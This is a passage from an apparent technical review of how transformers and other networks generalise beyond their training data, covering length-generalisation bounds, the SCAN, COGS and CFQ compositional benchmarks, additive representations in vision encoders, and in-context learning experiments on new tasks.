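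If the transformer also rounds inside attention, very small attention weights become zero and it can count only up to some threshold. A sufficient N then exists, but it grows exponentially with the transformer's precision, width and depth, and Yang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. For example, a one-layer transformer with 10 bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 1,024 a's. The correct output for every string shorter than 1,024 characters is no, so no amount of training on those strings can distinguish this rule from one that always outputs no.

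Izzo and colleagues, whose bounds cover transformers with one or two layers, show that a suitable short string can reproduce a transformer's internal behaviour on a long one, for instance by preserving the proportions of the different tokens. Two transformers that agree on the short strings must therefore nearly agree on the long ones. The two-layer bound is consistent with the impossibility result because the bound requires each layer's output to change smoothly with its input, and C-RASP programs appear to violate this requirement.

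*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) covers transformers with any number of layers that round everywhere and have no position codes. Such a transformer behaves like a machine that can stay in its current state or move forward, but can never return to an earlier state. To compare a trained model with the correct one, Henry and colleagues build one such machine that tracks both and stops when they disagree. If this machine can change state at most C times, then two models that disagree on any string must also disagree on one of at most C symbols.

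| Transformer | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|
| One layer, rounding everywhere (Izzo and colleagues) | Polynomial in the size of the weights, the number of symbols and 1/error, once inputs are long enough for attention to select only the top-scoring tokens |
| Two layers, exact arithmetic, smooth layers (Izzo and colleagues) | Finite, but can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights |
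| Two or more layers, no rounding inside attention (Yang and colleagues) | No computable bound |
| Any depth, rounding everywhere (Yang and colleagues) | Exponential in precision, width and depth |
| Any depth, rounding everywhere, no position codes (Henry and colleagues) | C symbols; with a two-symbol alphabet, C grows at most with the square of the depth at a given precision |

These bounds don't describe ordinary training, which uses only some of the possible strings and may not find the simplest rule that fits them. The impossibility result still matters in practice, because a problem that is hard for an ideal learner is unlikely to be easier for a real one. The positive results are less directly useful, because a training length sufficient for the ideal learner may not be enough for gradient descent. Henry and colleagues also say their constants are too large to give realistic figures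 for specific models.

### Why a few long strings can be worth many short ones

Training examples can be too short as well as too few. Consider a model that must report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. No string of 14 letters contains them all. Only about 3 in a million random strings of 15 letters do, compared with about 60% of random strings of 50 letters. A few random strings of 50 letters will therefore include a string with all 15 letters, which a hundred thousand random strings of 15 letters would probably lack.

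Henry and colleagues turn this into a general bound. With N random training strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

(s / (s − 1)) · B / (N · a(K)).

B grows with the sizes of the model and the correct rule. a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K attempts, each with success probability 1/s. It is a lower limit on the chance that a random string takes the comparison machine to a state it can never leave.

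Suppose there are two symbols and C is 10. If K is 9, a(K) is zero and no number of strings gives a guarantee. a(K) is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600, and total tokens by a factor of about 300. Doubling it again to 40 cuts the number of strings by only 41%, so total tokens go up. Henry and colleagues find that the best use of a fixed number of tokens is usually at a length of around s × C.

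They tested the prediction on three families of tasks, including the alphabet task, using strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, and larger rules needed both longer strings and more of them. The trained model's size made relatively little difference.

Long strings have an advantage partly because the strings are drawn at random. A 15-letter string chosen to contain every letter is just as informative as a long random one. Balancing the carry lengths in the addition experiments worked similarly, by making rare but informative cases common.

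The number of examples also explains an apparent exception to the C-RASP theory. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has an even number of a's and no more than 50 of them, so transformers should generalise to longer strings on this task, but in experiments they do not. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute this to the size of the program, which has to list all 26 even numbers from 0 to 50. A program that checks for more than 50 a's needs to store only the number 50, which takes six binary digits.

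Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the program, for transformers that round everywhere and for C-RASP programs that do not nest their counts. They improve on earlier, doubly exponential bounds by showing that if two programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times". There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. As the limit of 50 rises, the bound grows exponentially for the parity task but only polynomially for the counting task. This fits the experiments, in which counting generalised almost perfectly, though an upper bound does not show that parity needs so many examples.

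### Learning length from a related task

A model may not need long examples of a task if it has seen long examples of a similar one. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task did not generalise to longer sums. When the models also trained on subtraction with up to 32 digits, they could add numbers of up to about 32 digits in the better runs. The effect was similar when the extra training, also with up to 32 digits, covered two parts of addition: adding without carrying and marking where carries occur.

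The effect also appeared in string and maze tasks. For example, a model trained to trace a search through mazes of up to 32 nodes did better on larger mazes when it also learned to find the shortest path through mazes of up to 64 nodes. Longer inputs alone were not enough, since addition did not improve when the longer task was only to copy the first number, even though both tasks used the same input format.

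In the addition experiments, transfer worked best when the two tasks' training lengths were within a factor of two of each other, and accuracy stayed low on inputs longer than any in either task's training data. Results also varied between five models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Rotary encoding led to better transfer than no position encoding.

To see whether the tasks used the same parts of the model, Cai and colleagues examined its 36 attention heads. They replaced each head's output with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task, which gave a map of the heads that each task relied on. As training progressed, the maps for two related tasks were usually more alike when the model performed similarly on both tasks across input lengths. The pair of addition and copying the first number showed no such relation.

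This is only correlational evidence that transfer involves shared heads. A direct comparison of where the heads attended gave the same result for arithmetic but not for string tasks.

Pretraining on ordinary text and code may have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter language model, from different points in its pretraining and trained them on addition and shortest-path problems. The later versions generalised better to longer inputs. So whether an input is "longer than in training" depends on whether one counts only the examples of that task or all the data the model was trained on.

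### Three quantities called length

"Length" can mean the number of tokens in the input, the number of steps in the solution, or the size of the rule. The table shows how these can change separately in addition problems and in the parity tasks from the first section, where each hidden position takes one step.

| Change | Input tokens | Solution steps | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10-bit to 20-bit strings, hidden positions {2, 5, 9} | More | Same | Same |
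| From 381 + 618 to 381 + 619 | Same | More carries | Same |
| From hidden positions {2, 5, 9} to {2, 5, 7, 9} | Same | More | New |

A model can fail on problems with more steps even when it writes the steps out. In principle, a transformer with a chain of thought can carry out any computation, but Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) show in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that it cannot learn to extend every computation to longer chains. With standard position codes and a fixed set of symbols, the theory guarantees length generalisation only for problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Transformers without a chain of thought are limited to the same class.

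Kraus and colleagues overcome this limit in theory by changing how the model writes its steps. They give each item a unique marker, similar to an index hint, and let the number of markers grow with the problem. The model also records each change of value, such as "0 to 1", instead of just the new value. If a value starts at 0 and the record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the value must now be 1. The model can compute this by counting the changes, without finding the most recent entry.

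Models with a training length of 30 could compute parity at length 60 when they recorded changes, but not when they used an ordinary chain of thought. When models had to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, markers alone extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved results further.

Length tests vary different quantities. The length split of SCAN, a benchmark of simple commands, requires longer action sequences, while DataAlchemy, an artificial test bed, varies the length of the text and the number of steps separately. The rule can stay the same in both cases, and the task is new only if the rule changes, as it does in Ousherovitch and Wang's length extrapolation.

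## New combinations of familiar parts in the input

A person who understands "walk twice" and then learns the verb "jump" will also understand "jump twice". Compositional generalisation is this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The standard tests keep the same task, such as translating commands into actions, and use new combinations in the input. If the parts are whole tasks, such as sorting a list and reversing it, combining them creates a new task.

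### The coverage condition

A test of this ability has to make the combinations new without making the parts new. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state this condition formally. They distinguish primitives (the basic parts), rules for combining them, and composition types, each of which pairs a rule with the primitives it applies to. If P, R and C are the sets of primitives, rules and composition types, the condition is

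C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train.

The training set covers every primitive and rule used in the test set, but the two sets share no composition types. For example, a model could train on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and then have to translate "jump twice and turn left".

As with the pairs of numbers in the first section, even full coverage does not determine the right answer. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves this for unseen combinations of objects. In its example, cars brake when a signal shows "walk" to pedestrians. If every car in the training data has at most one signal, "brake if any signal shows walk" and "brake if an odd number of signals show walk" fit equally well. Suppose a car has two signals that both show "walk", nobody is crossing, and drivers do the opposite of what the rule requires 20% of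 the time. The chance of braking is then 80% under the first rule and 20% under the second.

Language benchmarks supply the missing assumption that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They tested 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time. When they divided the commands at random into training and test sets, the best design translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly.

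In the new-primitive split, training includes "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every command that does not contain it. The test consists of longer commands with "jump", and the best network scored 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also appears in longer training sequences, through the translations of commands such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only by itself.

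The networks' internal representations fit this explanation. The similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction, but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to training raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. Even the success with "turn left" was uneven, as one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

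In the length split, networks are trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. All its parts appear in training, but no training command joins an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase. The best network scored 20.8%.

A failure here could come from the new combination or from the output being longer than any in training. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) notes that long sequences are difficult for such networks anyway. Lake and Baroni tried to separate the two causes by preventing the network from stopping before the correct length. This raised the best score to 60.2% and removed about half of the errors. Accuracy still fell from 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 23% on those of 48, so stopping too early was not the only problem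 with length. The "jump" split is better evidence of a failure to combine, since "jump twice" needs only two actions.

### COGS

COGS, which Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced in *COGS*, tests whether a model can translate English sentences into logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from 0, and the asterisk stands for "the". The test has 21 kinds of case with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but in a place where it never appeared in training. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalisation as learning to fill fixed templates.

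The other three cases are structural, meaning that the arrangement of phrases is new. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects. The other two nest phrases more deeply than in training, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Training sentences have at most 2 levels of nesting, and test sentences have 3 to 12.

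Transformers averaged 35% accuracy on these cases, and two types of recurrent network averaged 32% and 16%, although all three scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences. Accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. Showing each new word in 100 training examples instead of one improved accuracy only on the lexical cases.

Deeper nesting also makes the output longer. Training outputs had at most 153 tokens, while test outputs had up to 480, and in 90% of the errors on nesting the model stopped too early. Its few correct outputs were all for three levels of nesting and had no more than 120 tokens. Length cannot fully explain the failure of one recurrent network, which got 68% of ordinary sentences with long outputs right but only 2% of sentences with deeper prepositional phrases. The transformer got only 13% of the long ordinary sentences right, so its failure on nesting is weak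 evidence about composition.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) point out in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that deeply nested sentences also need variable numbers that never occur in the training outputs, so these two cases do not fully meet the coverage condition. The missing numbers are unlikely to explain all the errors, since Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5% of them had the right structure but the wrong numbers.

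That leaves the move from object to subject as the clearest structural test, but its notation also causes difficulty. Objects come late in a sentence, so a phrase such as "the cake on the plate" never gets a low variable number in training. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details like this strongly affect COGS scores. According to Moisio and colleagues, adding filler words and changing the word order in the training sentences raised accuracy on this case from 0% to 20.5%. Notation therefore explains part of the failure, but most of the errors remained after these changes.

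### CFQ

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) presents CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 English questions paired with database queries. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 replaces a name, is paired with `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`. The designers compared the whole training and test sets instead of choosing particular combinations to withhold. They measured how much the sets differ in their atoms, the rules used to build each question, and in their compounds, which are combinations of those rules.

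For example, suppose training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The parts are the same, but they occur in different combinations. If p is an item's share of the training set and q its share of the test set, the divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

with α = 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The low value for compounds means that whether training contains a compound at all matters more than how often. If the test consisted of a single compound, D would be 1 when training lacked it, but only 0.37 when it made up 1% of the training compounds. With α = 0.5, the second figure would be 0.90.

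The main CFQ splits maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Compound divergence reaches about 0.7, so some compounds still occur in both the training and test sets. CFQ is therefore a graded version of the coverage condition, which requires no overlap. Three architectures scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on these splits. A common error was leaving out part of the question, such as the adjective "female".

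Test items in CFQ are also longer on average, but length matters less than in SCAN's length split. Keysers and colleagues compared many splits of the data and found that compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and the difference in length for only 11% to 22%. This is fairly strong evidence that the new combinations themselves were difficult for these networks.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

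Fu and Liu tested two pretrained language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on all three benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model to imitate the correct outputs, then continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The reinforcement learning figures are for the better of two reward schemes, and the original scores are for the best network in each benchmark's first paper.

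| Test | Original | Llama: fine-tuned, then RL | Qwen: fine-tuned, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3 | 69.0, 71.5 | 78.1, 79.1 |
| SCAN, length | 20.8 | 11.9, 23.4 | 18.4, 22.7 |
| COGS, all cases | 35 | 81.1, 83.9 | 82.1, 83.2 |
| CFQ, mean of three splits | 18.9 | 81.1, 83.9 | 78.7, 80.8 |

The large improvements on COGS and CFQ came before reinforcement learning. They are probably due largely to pretraining, which may have included similar questions and queries. On COGS, a model that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or 86%, so the overall scores do not show whether either model can handle new structures. On SCAN, the pretrained models did little better than the 2017 networks on length and worse on "turn left". Both are small models from 2024, so the scores do not show what the strongest current models can do.

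The reinforcement learning method samples eight answers to each training input and compares their rewards. The simpler of two reward schemes gives an exact match a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, and training makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model has no difference to learn from. The other scheme gives partial credit for using the right primitives and for arranging them in the right pattern.

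This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it can already produce, and Fu and Liu's results support that. On SCAN's length split, their fine-tuned Llama scored 11.0% with a single sampled answer and 23.8% with the best of ten. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, it scored 23.9% and 24.4%. The model got far more commands right on the first attempt, but hardly any more within ten attempts.

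Fine-tuned models tended to copy familiar patterns. On CFQ and a set of geography questions, their wrong answers contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training data. Reinforcement learning reduced this copying.

### More data and more varied data

COGS's structural cases are unfair by a standard that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019, because training never shows the relevant kind of phrase in its new role. Moisio and colleagues consider this standard too strict, since people readily understand a sentence whose subject has a structure that is new to them. But people have heard far more varied sentences than COGS contains, so Moisio and colleagues tested whether greater variety would also help a transformer.

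They measured type diversity, which is the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. "A cat", "a big cat" and "a cat that walked" are noun phrases built in different ways, but replacing "cat" with "dog" does not raise this count. The test again moved phrases such as "the cake on the plate" from object to subject. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

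| Added to training | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|
| More sentences with the original structures | 1.7% |
| Subjects such as "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row contains 60% more sentences than the original training set, which gave a score of 2.1%, so quantity alone did not help. The verb tenses are another check because they add variety without adding new kinds of noun phrase, and their effect was small compared with the variation between runs. The last step is weaker evidence that variety in general helps. Its artificial phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", closely resemble "the dog on a deck", so the model may have had to generalise only slightly.

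Moisio and colleagues also trained transformers on 120 versions of SCAN with similar amounts of data. Adding verbs improved accuracy on "jump", and adding structures of the same kind improved accuracy on a new structure, in each case from between 0% and 3% to between 60% and 90%. Structural generalisation was no harder than lexical generalisation when the training data were about equally varied in both respects, so the earlier gap on COGS may reflect its training data more than a limit of transformers. The wrong kind of variety could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs, adding 90 new verb-phrase structures lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because each construction then had fewer examples.

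In CFQ, higher compound divergence went with lower accuracy, but in the SCAN versions, extra constructions raised both compound divergence and accuracy. The comparison is not exact, because the extra constructions also raised atom divergence, which CFQ keeps low. Still, divergence alone does not determine how hard a test is, since training material that never appears in the test can help a model learn which parts are interchangeable.

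In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on some combinations of two attributes, such as colour and shape, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen combinations improved when the training data included more attribute values and more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations. With enough variety, the networks represented each image as the sum of one vector per attribute.

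Such sums reduce the number of training combinations needed to generalise. If each representation is a colour vector plus a shape vector, then blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square. This is the additive rule from the earlier example with pairs of numbers, applied to internal representations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two training combinations for each attribute value are then enough to generalise to all the others. For four colours and four shapes, that means 8 of the 16 combinations.

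### When representations have to add up

A year later the same researchers asked whether this structure is necessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider an encoder that turns each image into a vector and a linear readout that predicts each attribute from it. They define ideal compositional generalisation by three conditions:

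- **Divisibility:** for every combination of attributes, some vector exists that the readout would assign to it.
- **Transferability:** a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations is right about all combinations.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

They prove that, for attributes with two values each, these conditions force every representation to be a sum of one vector per attribute. The change from one value to the other must also be orthogonal (at right angles) to the same change for any other attribute. The proof applies to readouts trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. For k attributes, the permitted sets can be either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, or all sets made of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute.

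A two-dimensional example shows why it is not enough for vectors to be sums of parts. In both columns below, each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, but only in the first column is the change in colour at right angles to the change in shape.

| Image | Orthogonal | Not orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
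| Blue circle | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Suppose the colour readout is trained on everything except the red circle. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which in both columns is halfway between the red square and the blue square, where the first coordinate is 0.5. The red circle falls on the red side of this boundary in the first column, but in the second its first coordinate is 1, so the readout classifies it as blue.

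The general proof also relies on each boundary having the widest margin. Only the training points closest to a boundary determine its position, and stability requires every training point to be one of these closest points. Changing the shape therefore cannot affect the colour score, and changing the colour always shifts the representation by the same vector. The colour readout points along this vector, so any shift due to shape must be orthogonal to it.

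Conversely, orthogonal parts that add up guarantee compositional generalisation in the same setting. But the word "requires" in the paper's title applies only when the encoder is fixed, the readout is linear, and stability means identical probabilities after retraining. A model that classifies every combination correctly but becomes slightly more or less confident after retraining does not meet the stability condition.

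Uselis and colleagues measured how closely existing encoders fit this pattern, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. On three image datasets, a sum of attribute vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between changes in different attributes was about 0.1, where 0 means orthogonal, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder.

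Encoders whose representations were closer to a sum also did better on unseen combinations. This correlation is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that the additive structure caused the better performance.

### Compositional representations without compositional behaviour

If each word has one vector, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum, so a plain sum cannot represent who is chasing whom. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examine an alternative, the tensor product representation. It multiplies the vector for each word by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and then adds the products. "Cats" therefore contributes differently as a subject than as an object.

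McCoy and colleagues fitted this scheme to the internal representations of seven language models. When they replaced the original representations with the fitted versions, the models' behaviour hardly changed. The researchers could also move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

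The scheme worked for "scientist" as a subject even though the sentences used to fit it had the word only in other roles. This shows that the language model encodes words and roles systematically. However, the model had almost certainly seen "scientist" as a subject in pretraining, so the result does not show that it can handle new combinations.

Moisio and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2022), Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) and Redhardt and colleagues (2026) as evidence that compositional representations do not necessarily lead to compositional behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B may be another example. It is one of the seven models with this structure, yet a fine-tuned version scored only 11.9% on SCAN's length split. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed and the SCAN outputs were also longer than those in training.

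This is consistent with the theorem about orthogonal parts. The theorem assumes that the representation of an unseen combination is also the sum of the representations of its parts, but a network may have learned this structure only for familiar inputs. The theorem also concerns a linear readout of separate attributes, whereas a model that writes a long sequence can represent the command correctly and still make a mistake while producing the output.

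One response is to measure the structure during evaluation. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes a metric called homomorphism error, which is low when the representation of a whole expression can be computed from those of its parts. Another response is to build the structure into the network. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) designed an attention mechanism that operates on tensor product representations. It generalised to new combinations better than existing components in controlled tests.

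## New tasks inferred from examples in the prompt

SCAN and COGS keep the task fixed and change the input. In-context learning also makes it possible to test a model on a new task with ordinary-looking inputs, where the model has to infer the task from solved examples in the prompt.

In the usual experiment, each training sequence has the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … One hidden function produces every y in a sequence, and the function changes from one sequence to the next. The model predicts each y from the current x and the earlier pairs. No single function fits all the sequences, so training favours weights that encode a procedure for working out the current function. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as learning in two loops, an outer loop that changes the weights across many sequences and an inner loop within each sequence. What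 the inner loop can learn depends on the sequences in the outer loop.

### Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of dice rolls, each from one loaded die in a fixed set. To predict the next roll, a model can either work out which die in the set best explains the rolls so far and use that die's odds, or count how often each face has come up. Both methods work for a die from the set, but only counting works for any other die.

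The first method is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a prior probability p(θ) for each task, which is how often the task occurs in training. After seeing the examples D, it updates this to

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(D | θ′) p(θ′),

where the sum runs over all tasks. If θ never occurs in training, p(θ) is zero and so is the result, however well θ explains the examples.

Suppose training contains only the functions y = x and y = 2x, with random noise of variance 0.25, and the examples in the prompt come from y = 5x. At x = 1 the answer is about 5, so y = x misses by about 4 and y = 2x by about 3. With this noise, the probability of a miss is proportional to exp(−2 × miss²), which makes y = 2x about 1.2 million times as likely as y = x. Both functions fit very poorly, but the learner compares them only with each other. Further examples increase the probability it assigns to y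 = 2x and never lead it to y = 5x.

This learner also has the lowest possible average error on the training distribution. A transformer that reached this minimum would therefore fail on new tasks in the same way, so any transformer that succeeds on them has not reached it.

### Fresh tasks from the same distribution

A new task may come from the distribution that the training tasks were drawn from, or from a region that training excluded. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the first case in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each of their tasks is a list of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution, and the output is the weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. They trained transformers on fixed sets of up to about a million tasks and tested them on new weights from the same normal distribution.

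The study compared the transformers with two ideal methods, a Bayesian learner that knows only the training tasks and ridge regression. Ridge regression fits weights to the examples while pulling them slightly towards zero, and it is optimal when any weights from the normal distribution can occur. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian learner and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression.

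The decisive change came between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Below this threshold, more training sequences per task made the transformer behave more like the learner with a fixed list. Above it, more sequences made the transformer behave more like ridge regression, even though the fixed list would have given a lower training error. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of weights in each task doubled, which is much slower than the growth in the space of possible tasks.

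These test tasks had zero probability under the fixed list, but not under the normal distribution that generated it. Success on them means filling gaps in a sample, although Raventós and colleagues call the tasks fundamentally new and Yan and colleagues call the equivalent dice out-of-distribution.

The two methods can coexist in one model. Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three common tasks and the rest from many rare ones. In the dice experiment, they removed the directions that encode the common tasks from the model's internal states. The model lost all of its gain from the prompt on those tasks, but only 12% of its gain on new dice. When they instead removed a different set of directions, it lost 96% of its gain on new dice and 4% on the common tasks.

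It is less clear why greater variety produces the change. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per rare task constant as they added tasks, the shift towards counting disappeared over the range they could test. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that extra data per task favours ridge regression above the threshold, unless the threshold in their set-up lies beyond that range.

### The spherical-cap experiment

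Goddard and colleagues studied the second case, in which training excludes part of the task space. Their tasks are also linear functions, but with ten weights that form a vector of length 1, so the possible tasks make up the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Training tasks come only from a cap of this sphere, which contains every vector within a given angle of a fixed direction. An angle of 90 degrees gives half the sphere, and 180 degrees gives all of it.

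Twelve transformers were trained, one for each cap angle from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. Each training sequence used a new task from the cap, so the models saw varied tasks within it. The test tasks came from narrow bands at increasing angles from the cap's centre, and each model made its final prediction after seeing 49 solved examples.

Transformers trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and failed outside it. With larger caps, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere on the sphere. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the answers raised the threshold to about 135 degrees.

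The model succeeds only once training covers most of the sphere. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the surface, and one of 135 degrees covers more than 99%. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold was also about 120 degrees in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%. The threshold didn't depend on the number of layers, but it did depend on the type of function. It was about 135 degrees for a yes-or-no version of the task, and 60 or 135 degrees for small nonlinear networks, depending on how their parameters were sampled.

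Above the threshold, the transformer does far better outside the cap than the Bayes-optimal learner. That learner gives tasks outside the cap zero probability, so it can at best choose the nearest task inside. If the true task is directly opposite the centre of a 120-degree cap, the nearest task inside is 60 degrees away. The squared distance between the two vectors is 2 − 2 cos 60° = 1, which is also the average squared error on the test inputs. Answering 0 every time would give the same error, and more examples would not reduce the learner's error.

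"Optimal" here refers only to tasks from the cap. Ordinary least squares, which finds the weights that best fit the examples, uses no information about the cap and recovers any ten weights from ten noise-free examples. The wide-cap transformers performed much like least squares, but with a small remaining error. Transformers trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees beat least squares on their own tasks when the prompt was short, because information about the likely weights makes up for missing examples.

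Goddard and colleagues conclude that the wide-cap transformers generalise because they fail to learn the Bayes-optimal solution. One possible reason for this failure is that knowing the weights avoid 6% of the sphere hardly improves a prediction. Knowing that the weights lie within 15 degrees of a given direction helps much more.

Another 480 models were trained to separate the effect of the cap's width from that of the number of tasks. Four models were trained for each combination of the same 12 angles and ten numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. The results fell into three phases. Success here means an error below 1% of the largest possible error.

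| Training tasks | Inside the cap | Outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The two kinds of variety interact. A few tasks spread over a wide cap gave poor results even inside it, probably because the tasks were too far apart.

A further test used weight vectors shorter than 1, with directions from the same cap as in training. Models trained on caps of at least about 45 degrees handled these tasks well, which Goddard and colleagues describe as generalising beyond the sphere. All of these tasks are outside the training support, since every training vector had length 1, but some are inside its convex hull. The hull of a cap contains every shorter vector whose component along the cap's central direction is at least the cosine of the cap's angle. For caps of 90 degrees or more, that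 includes all the shorter test vectors. For a 45-degree cap, that component must be at least 0.71, so a vector of length 0.5 is always outside.

Tests on the sphere itself avoid this ambiguity. No point on a sphere is an average of other points on it, so a task of length 1 outside the cap is outside both the support and the hull. Success on these tasks is therefore stronger evidence of extrapolation than success on the shorter vectors.

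The experiment changed only the tasks. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* that a one-layer transformer may do no better than guessing under some covariate shifts, where the inputs change instead.

### Choosing the trained function with the lowest error

Wang, Wang and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (2024). They trained three transformers, each on one class of functions with 20 inputs: linear functions, quadratic functions (which take a weighted sum of the squared inputs) and small ReLU networks. They then tested each model on the other classes.

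Given enough examples, each transformer performed about as well as a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions behaved on quadratic ones as if it were computing the best linear fit. Such a fit can be useless. If y = x² and the inputs are symmetric around zero, the best line through the origin is flat, so the prediction is always 0, and more examples only make this wrong prediction more stable.

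The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions did especially badly on new classes when the prompt contained exactly 20 examples. Linear regression has the same weakness when the number of examples equals the number of weights, which supports the view that the transformers were applying the method they had learned in training.

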